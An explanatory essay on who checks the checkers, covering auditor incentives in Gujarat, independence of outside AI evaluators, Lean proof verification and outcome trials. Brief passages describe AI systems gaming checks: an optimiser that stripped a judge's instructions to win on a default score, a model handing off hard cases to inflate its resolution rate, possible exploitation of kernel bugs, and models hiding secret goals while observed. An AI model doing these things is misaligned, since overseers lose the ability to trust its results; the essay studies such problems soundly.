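Hurwicz disagrees with economists who claim that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself because no one can gain by departing from it alone. He argues that the usual calculation covers only the moves that the rules allow. An auction might give every bidder a reason to bid honestly, but a bidder could still bribe the auctioneer. The people involved are playing a larger game that includes bribery and forgery, and the rules hold only if obeying them is also in their interest in that game.

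Hurwicz describes several ways to enforce rules without an endless series of guards. A few rules need no guard. For example, spikes at a car park exit slash the tyres of anyone driving out the wrong way. Some officials are honest by conviction and have the power to discipline others. Voters can remove a supervisor who tolerates corruption, and have a reason to because they suffer from it.

Guards can also form a circle. One guard watches the treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. Suppose watching properly takes effort that each guard values at $1 a day, and an alert guard always catches a lazy one, who then pays a $5 fine. If the others are alert, each guard does best to stay alert too, even though no one is at the top.

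But if the others are all lazy, a guard who joins them saves $1 and risks nothing, so everyone being lazy is also an equilibrium. Hurwicz makes a similar point, that a normally law-abiding person may see no advantage in obeying the law when everyone else is breaking it. The circle also works only if being watched makes guards honest, which Hurwicz assumes.

Collusion is a bigger problem. In a Nash equilibrium, no guard gains by changing plans alone, but the three guards could agree to empty the treasury and share the money. Hurwicz mentions a real agency whose staff took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who did the same with their own supervisors. Adding another supervisor to that chain would only have added another person to pay. The bribery ended when higher judicial officials set up a sting, which advanced their careers and protected them from blame. They did not have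 to be selfless, because they gained more by exposing the corruption than by ignoring it.

Larger fines don't necessarily prevent collusion. An auditor who faces a $100,000 fine would rather pay a checker $90,000 to keep quiet, and doubling the fine doubles the bribe the auditor would pay. Giving the checker a reward as large as the fine removes the temptation to take the bribe. But the reward also gives a dishonest checker a reason to invent offences, so somebody else has to be able to verify the evidence.

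### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a change in auditors' incentives in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. A private auditor visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the state regulator. An auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work, and nobody could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

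But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. A proper audit of a typical factory in the study cost around 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying about 24,000 (roughly $480) on average, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories and lasted two years. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator changed the terms:

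- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings on unannounced visits, called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

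Towards the end, the researchers also back-checked a sample of the other factories without warning their auditors. The table compares the two groups. Its last two rows count readings of suspended particles, such as soot and dust, that fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit.

| | Usual terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| All readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
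| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The new terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit. The improvement doesn't seem to come from hiring better people, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked for both groups of factories in the second year, and those same firms reported more violations where the new terms applied.

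Some of the gap between the audits and the back-checks may not come from false reporting. Factories knew when the auditor was coming but not when the back-check would take place, so a factory could have run its filters for the audit and switched them off afterwards, making the auditor's low reading accurate. But this hardly explains why so many readings fell just under the limit. Duflo and colleagues also expect such tricks to be more common under the new terms, if anything, which would make the reform look less effective than it was.

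About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group with honest auditing. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which was also not statistically significant. The dirtiest factories seem to have made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

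The size of this effect is less certain than that of the effect on the auditors. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings were genuine, since those factories had also polluted heavily before.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, so the payments probably helped on their own. The changes also support one another. Without random assignment, an auditor could still win clients by being known as lenient, even with back-checks, and auditors on a flat fee could still take bribes if nobody back-checked their work.

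This chain had only two levels. The colleges that did the back-checks weren't allowed to audit factories of this class, so they didn't need to please these factories to win future business.

### What a long chain costs

The back-checks covered a fifth of the readings but could influence all of them, because auditors didn't know which ones the engineers would repeat. An auditor who cares only about money stays honest if

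p × L > g,

where p is the chance of getting caught, L is the loss if that happens, and g is the gain from lying.

Suppose an auditor can gain $20,000 in future business by hiding a fault. If a second team rechecks one report in ten and finds four out of five hidden faults, the chance of catching a hidden fault is 8 per cent, so the auditor must stand to lose more than $250,000 for hiding it to be unprofitable on average. If the auditor has only $100,000 to lose, the chance must exceed 20 per cent, which means rechecking more than a quarter of the reports. Reducing the gain may be cheaper. If clients can't choose their auditor and the gain falls to $5,000, rechecking one report in ten is enough for any loss above $62,500.

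Sampling also limits the cost of a long chain. If each level rechecks a tenth of the work of the level below, even an endless chain costs about 1.11 times as much as the first level. Scriven's series of evaluations also gets cheaper at each level, but his later evaluators save money by looking less closely. With sampling, each recheck can be as thorough as the original work because each level has fewer cases to check. In practice the chain soon runs out of cases. If there are 10,000 audits, the successive samples contain 1,000, 100, 10 and finally 1, which the head of the regulator could check in person.

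With samples of 20 per cent, as in Gujarat, an endless chain costs 1.25 times as much as the first level alone. The total grows quickly if each level needs scarcer experts. If every recheck costs five times as much as the work it repeats, a chain with 10 per cent samples costs twice as much as the first level. If every recheck costs ten times as much, each level costs the same as the one below and the total has no limit.

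Sampling is much better at catching repeated lying than a single lie. With p at 8 per cent, an auditor who lies in 50 reports has about a 98 per cent chance of being caught, while one who lies in a single report has an 8 per cent chance. This matters for AI because a developer may release only a few important models a year, and one false report could cause most of the harm. Evaluators could instead sample within each report, for example by having a second team reread a tenth of the test transcripts. But that team would need access to the model to repeat a test, whereas an engineer in Gujarat could go back to the same chimney.

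### Who chooses the outside evaluators of AI?

The developer usually chooses its outside evaluators. OpenAI has supported outside testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and it coordinated a wide range of such tests for GPT-5. The evaluators depend on OpenAI for access to unreleased models.

In the autumn of 2026, the two leading American developers began to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that a team from METR has started to receive "employee-like" access and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic adds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine. Both commitments are voluntary, though Anthropic and other companies had also pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

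OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access on September 12. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as its first assessors. The pilot's rules cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees with that description, but welcomes the choice of assessors and points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to act.

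According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, to find out how well they detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The regress argument seems to imply a need for this kind of outside meta-evaluation, but Transluce needed OpenAI's agreement to do it.

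Even an evaluator that takes no fee needs the company's permission to see its models, and the company can decline to renew a pilot. The fear of losing access could therefore influence an evaluator in the same way that the fear of losing a client influences a Gujarati auditor. There is no direct evidence that this fear has softened any AI evaluation. In finance, however, Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

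A right to publish reduces the danger, especially if evaluators can also disclose the limits of their work. Apollo Research insisted on being free to explain the conditions it worked under, a practice it calls "meta-transparency". METR similarly disclosed that OpenAI could redact its report on the Hugging Face attack. Readers can then allow for what the evaluators couldn't see, although they still don't know what it was.

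An AI version of the Gujarat reform would go further. Developers would pay into a common fund, an independent body would assign the evaluators and guarantee their access, and a second team would repeat a randomly chosen part of the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes assurance levels that would make clear what an audit can and cannot conclude, and lists credible oversight of auditors among its requirements.

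Random assignment would achieve less in AI than in Gujarat, because so few organisations can do the evaluations. METR already evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI. People also move between evaluators and AI companies, as when a founding member of Apollo Research went to work at OpenAI. Experience at a company makes people better evaluators, but an evaluator who hopes for a job there has a reason to be lenient.

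### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company.

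OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini there had been a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and didn't link the dismissals to METR or the attack. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

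The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that OpenAI was still working out its policies for such an investigation while the investigation was under way, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies as they stood.

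Wang's case concerned an executive's email account, which she could read because she had helped with recruiting. According to the letter, she had asked the IT department to remove her access, which it failed to do, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been discussing industry-wide commitments with outside groups and says he removed sensitive details from anything he shared. All three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press.

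Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. Both could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing an assigned job in good faith. The letter expressed a fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or narrowing its access. The work continued, as METR's place in the November pilot shows. METR's access was narrower than Altman had promised, but no public evidence connects that to the dismissals.

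The dismissals may make other employees more cautious, whatever the reason for them. Evaluators inside a company learn a lot from its staff, and an employee who doesn't know which conversations could get them fired will probably say less. The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. This seems right whichever account of the dismissals is true, because clear rules would protect both the company's secrets and its employees.

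### Evaluating the evaluations

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, think the problem goes beyond individual evaluators, because AI tests come from the same industry as the models and the same commercial pressures shape both. When a benchmark stops being useful, the usual response is to write a harder one. Gasser and colleagues want oversight bodies to also find out why it stopped being useful, since this shows how developers and models adapt to being tested.

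They propose that every major evaluation should lapse after a set time unless someone shows that it still measures what it should. Several measures that limit one another would replace single overall scores, and evaluators with different incentives would examine the same system. Bodies whose main job is to evaluate evaluations would also watch for warning signs, such as a sudden rise to near-perfect scores or better scores without better results in real use.

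The essay compares AI oversight to the Hubble Space Telescope, launched in 1990 with a misshapen main mirror. The mirror passed its tests because the testing equipment was miscalibrated, and no effective independent check caught the error. The comparison supports the call for independent checks, but the Hubble error was an honest mistake, so it offers little evidence about evaluators who gain by misreporting.

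Gasser and colleagues overstate some of their argument. They call the decay of metrics inevitable, but the ranking of image classifiers on ImageNet survived a decade of intense competition. They also write that models adapt to an evaluation while it is happening. A model can recognise a test and change its behaviour, but its parameters normally stay fixed until the developer retrains it, so the developer's incentives still matter a great deal.

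Expiry dates are a good idea because they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep a test. Popular measures are otherwise hard to retire, as Goodhart found with M3. But the companies that score well on a test would have the most reason to pay for evidence in its favor, so somebody else should collect that evidence. Using several measures also makes it easier for a company to advertise only its best results, unless it has to publish them all.

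The proposed bodies would have interests too. A body whose budget depended on finding worn-out tests would have a reason to find them. Gasser and colleagues want such bodies to keep questioning their own methods, but leave it to future research to determine which institutions and incentives would make them do so. Hurwicz's examples suggest that this would require outsiders who gain by exposing a body's mistakes.

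They would also rather have engineers, independent researchers and affected users regularly review a system than hold it to a fixed number. Such reviews should be harder to game than a number, but the reviewers could also be harder to check. The back-checks in Gujarat worked because two honest people who measure the same chimney in the same way should get similar readings. But two honest panels could easily disagree about whom an AI system is harming, so a panel member with something to gain could bias the verdict with little risk of being caught.

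## What kinds of evidence can stop the chain of checks?

Machine-checked proofs can stop the chain for questions people can state exactly, and outcomes outside the test can stop it when it is safe to wait for them. Neither depends on a panel's opinion, but both still leave people something to check, and some of the most important questions about AI can't be answered by either.

### Why a simple program can check a brilliant proof

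Checking a solution is often easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check 83 × 97, no matter who suggested it. Formal proof extends this advantage to mathematics in general. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, almost always by computer.

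Mathematicians' favourite program for checking proofs is Lean. In Lean, a statement is a kind of description, and a proof is an object that fits it. People or AI agents can build the object however they like. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the rules of logic or something the kernel has already accepted. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

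The kernel therefore checks a proof the same way whether it comes from a genius, a careless student or an AI model trying to cheat. An AI judge that is no better than the model it grades can at most double the value of human labels. The kernel is far less capable than the models whose proofs it checks, but this doesn't matter because it never has to find an argument or decide whether one is persuasive.

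Until recently, few proofs were formalized because people had to translate them by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, according to Hales, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had taken 11 days and 13 million lines.

### The enormous theorem

The largest case so far is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group is built from finite simple groups. The theorem is that each finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups.

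About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. They announced its completion in 1983, but it still had a gap, and filling it in 2004 took another 1,221 pages. Trust in the theorem rested on many experts who had each checked a part.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which translated the proof into about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel checked every logical step.

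The work exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were typing mistakes, wrong table entries or missing conditions, but 34 were more serious. The worst concerned a step called the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, traces the problem to a 1986 proof by Walter, which relied on a claim that fails for one group, PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon and proved a new theorem to get around the problem.

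The experts were right to trust the classification, which turned out to be true. But a faulty argument for a key step had been in print for 40 years, in one of the most celebrated proofs in mathematics. Human readers can skim a step that looks plausible, but the kernel can't accept it without a valid argument.

### What people still have to check

Lean can confirm that somebody has proved a statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

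This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the code required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no such n would exist, and Lean would accept a very short proof of a statement that has no bearing on Fermat's problem.

To know what Axiom proved, people need to understand the around 5,600 lines of definitions that its statement uses. At a minute a line, reading them would take about 93 hours, while reading 43.1 million lines would take 82 years, day and night. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

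This is less circular than it sounds. If the code misdescribed the Monster, the largest sporadic group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and no proof of it would pass. A definition that let in too many groups would be harder to notice, because the theorem would still be true, only weaker.

Sometimes the Lean code doesn't attempt the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code, and Xena counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but someone who reads only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that its main theorem has been checked in Lean.

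A good precaution is for someone other than the prover to write the statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends this for proofs that may be malicious, including any AI-generated proof that nobody has reviewed. A trusted person writes a "challenge" file with the statement but no proof. A program called comparator then confirms that the submitted proof has exactly the same statement and definitions, uses only permitted axioms and passes several checkers. Reservoir, Lean's index of software packages, describes a July 2026 case in which a proof of the odd order theorem (an early part of the classification) met a challenge that others had written independently.

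A valid Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof in the accompanying paper is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't correspond to its written proof. It also proves that no computer program can, in general, resolve the ambiguities in mathematical writing. Neither result undermines the Lean proof or prevents people from settling what a particular statement means. But the mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse part of it.

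### Who checks the checker?

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the "disproof" exploited a missing check in the kernel that allowed a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

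Users can guard against such bugs by running a second checker that somebody else wrote. But the one Kumar used, nanoda, also accepted the false proof, because of a different bug. Its developer had already fixed that bug, but Kumar's copy was a week out of date. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that got past a kernel, and compared relying on one to towing a spare car that breaks down as well.

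Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. This answers part of Paulson's objection, although people had gone looking for these bugs, and no one had believed a false theorem because of them.

Lean now also comes with con-leche, a checker that has a proof of its own reliability. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) explains that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under heavy supervision by the programmer Joachim Breitner. The official kernel checked the proof, which seems circular, but this could hide an error only if the official kernel had a bug that this particular proof happened to trigger. Claude could in principle have exploited such a bug on purpose, but Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean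 unless asked to.

The proof also assumes that a standard version of set theory contains no contradiction. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The chain therefore ends in an assumption that mathematicians already accept for almost all their other work. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

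### Why software tests prove less

Developers usually test software by running it on some inputs and comparing each output with the expected one. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, so a million tests leave nearly all of them untried, and a program that only stored the million expected answers would pass. A formal proof covers every input, so a program can't pass by memorising the answers to a sample.

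A proof still covers only what the proved statement specifies. Suppose the statement is that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and an AI model trained to produce verified programs would be rewarded for writing it. To rule it out, the statement must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. In terms of M = G + ξ, a proof can show for certain that a program meets the measure, M, but it doesn't reduce the discrepancy, ξ, between M and the goal, G.

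Mechanical checks can also be untrustworthy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* recommends that they should be able to overrule an AI judge's approval, but never the other way round. In one of its examples, an AI optimiser was rewriting a judge's instructions to bring the judge's scores closer to those of experts. It replaced the instructions with a placeholder, and the judge stopped giving scores. The scoring program filled in 3 out of 5 for everything, which happened to reduce the average error against the experts' scores from 0.96 to 0.92, so the program selected the version with no instructions.

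### Predictions fixed in advance

Most of what people want to know about AI can't be proved mathematically. A hospital that wants to know whether a model's diagnoses will be right can find out by following the patients. A test's predictive validity is how well its scores predict this kind of later performance.

Evaluators measure how well scores predict results by writing down predictions based on the scores and later comparing them with what happens. Suppose a benchmark score leads a company to predict that a model will complete 80 per cent of 200 jobs correctly. The model completes 140, or 70 per cent. Luck would typically move the result by about 3 percentage points, so the prediction was clearly too high.

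The predictions have to be made before the results are known because it is easy to find a benchmark that fits known results. With ten models, a benchmark unrelated to the outcome still has a 5 per cent chance of a correlation with it above 0.55. Someone who checks twenty independent benchmarks of this kind has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one that correlates this strongly.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025, published in *Nature* in April 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to make such predictions for individual questions. An average score is little help with this. DeepSeek-R1's score of 79.8 per cent on a mathematics contest, for example, doesn't show which questions it would get right.

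The researchers wrote 18 rubrics for rating how much a question demands of an ability or a kind of knowledge, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. An AI model applied them to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, producing 289,944 ratings. They then ran 15 language models on the questions to find the level each model could handle on each scale. If a model's levels on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the question demands a 4 on the second scale and the model's level is 2.

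One rubric covers volume separately from reasoning, which keeps a test from conflating the two. A model that gets each simple addition right 97 per cent of the time will get all ten right in a set of ten only about 74 per cent of the time, even though no single sum is harder.

A predictor based on these ratings did better than ones that used the text of the questions directly, especially on tasks and benchmarks it hadn't seen. That makes it more useful than an average score to someone with a new task. But it predicted answers to other benchmark questions, not real-world outcomes such as a patient's recovery. The method also relies on an AI model's ratings, although Zhou and colleagues found that these agreed well with human ratings.

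### Trials of real work

METR measured real work directly in a randomised trial in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

The tools dated from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current models. It still shows why outcomes are worth measuring, because the developers misjudged even the direction of the effect, and rising coding scores at the time would have led most people to expect a gain.

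METR began a larger trial later that year, but many developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the work where AI helped most. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, but the margin of error included no effect. METR considered the data unreliable and decided to change the design. As a tool becomes more useful, fewer people are willing to work without it, which makes the comparison less reliable.

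### Why outcomes can mislead

Outcomes are also slow and noisy. A six-month trial may end after the developer has replaced the model. If the standard deviation of task times equals their average, comparing two equal groups from a total of 246 tasks gives a typical error of about 13 per cent of the average time. Halving that error takes four times as many tasks. Researchers can reduce the error by adjusting for each task's expected duration, but small effects remain hard to detect.

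Campbell's law also applies to outcomes once someone is rewarded for them. Suppose a company pays for a customer-service model according to the share of cases the model resolves. Half the cases are easy, and the model resolves 90 per cent of those and 50 per cent of the hard ones, or 70 per cent overall. If it passes four-fifths of the hard cases to human staff, it resolves 83 per cent of the rest, even though the model hasn't improved. The company could prevent this by assigning cases at random and counting every assigned case, including those the model passes on.

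Davies's advice to target the thing itself is therefore hard to follow even with outcomes, because people still reward a record of the outcome, which someone has to define and keep. An outcome works best as a check when no one's pay and no model's training depends on it. For example, user complaints can reveal what a hidden test leaves out, but a model trained to reduce complaints might learn to make its failures harder to notice.

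### Questions that neither can settle

| Question about an AI system | Machine-checked proof | Outcomes outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| Has it proved this theorem? | Yes, once people have checked the statement | Not needed |
| Does its sorting program work on every list? | Yes, with a complete specification | Can reveal requirements the specification left out |
| Does it save programmers time? | No | Yes, with a randomised trial |
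| Are its diagnoses right? | No | Yes, for illnesses that later tests can confirm |
| Would it help someone make a biological weapon? | No | Too dangerous to wait for |
| Does it secretly pursue goals of its own? | No | Perhaps only after it has done harm |
| Is its proposed research direction a good one? | No | Perhaps, after years |

A proof can't settle the question about secret goals because nobody knows how to write "has no secret goals" as an exact statement about billions of parameters. Waiting doesn't settle it either, since a model with secret goals may behave well for as long as that serves those goals. For the weapons question, researchers can run a trial on a harmless substitute, such as ordinary laboratory work, to see whether novices do better with AI. That gives evidence, but somebody has to judge how well the substitute represents the dangerous task.

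Judging research is becoming a practical problem. METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Its latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), has a full title that says these abilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models are still weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. Reinforcement learning works well where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

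In one of METR's new tasks, models had to design an AI evaluation. METR's staff read the designs and didn't consider any of them useful. The staff are probably right, since designing evaluations is their job, but no proof could confirm their verdict. Testing the verdict against outcomes would mean building some of the rejected evaluations and waiting to see whether their results predicted anything.
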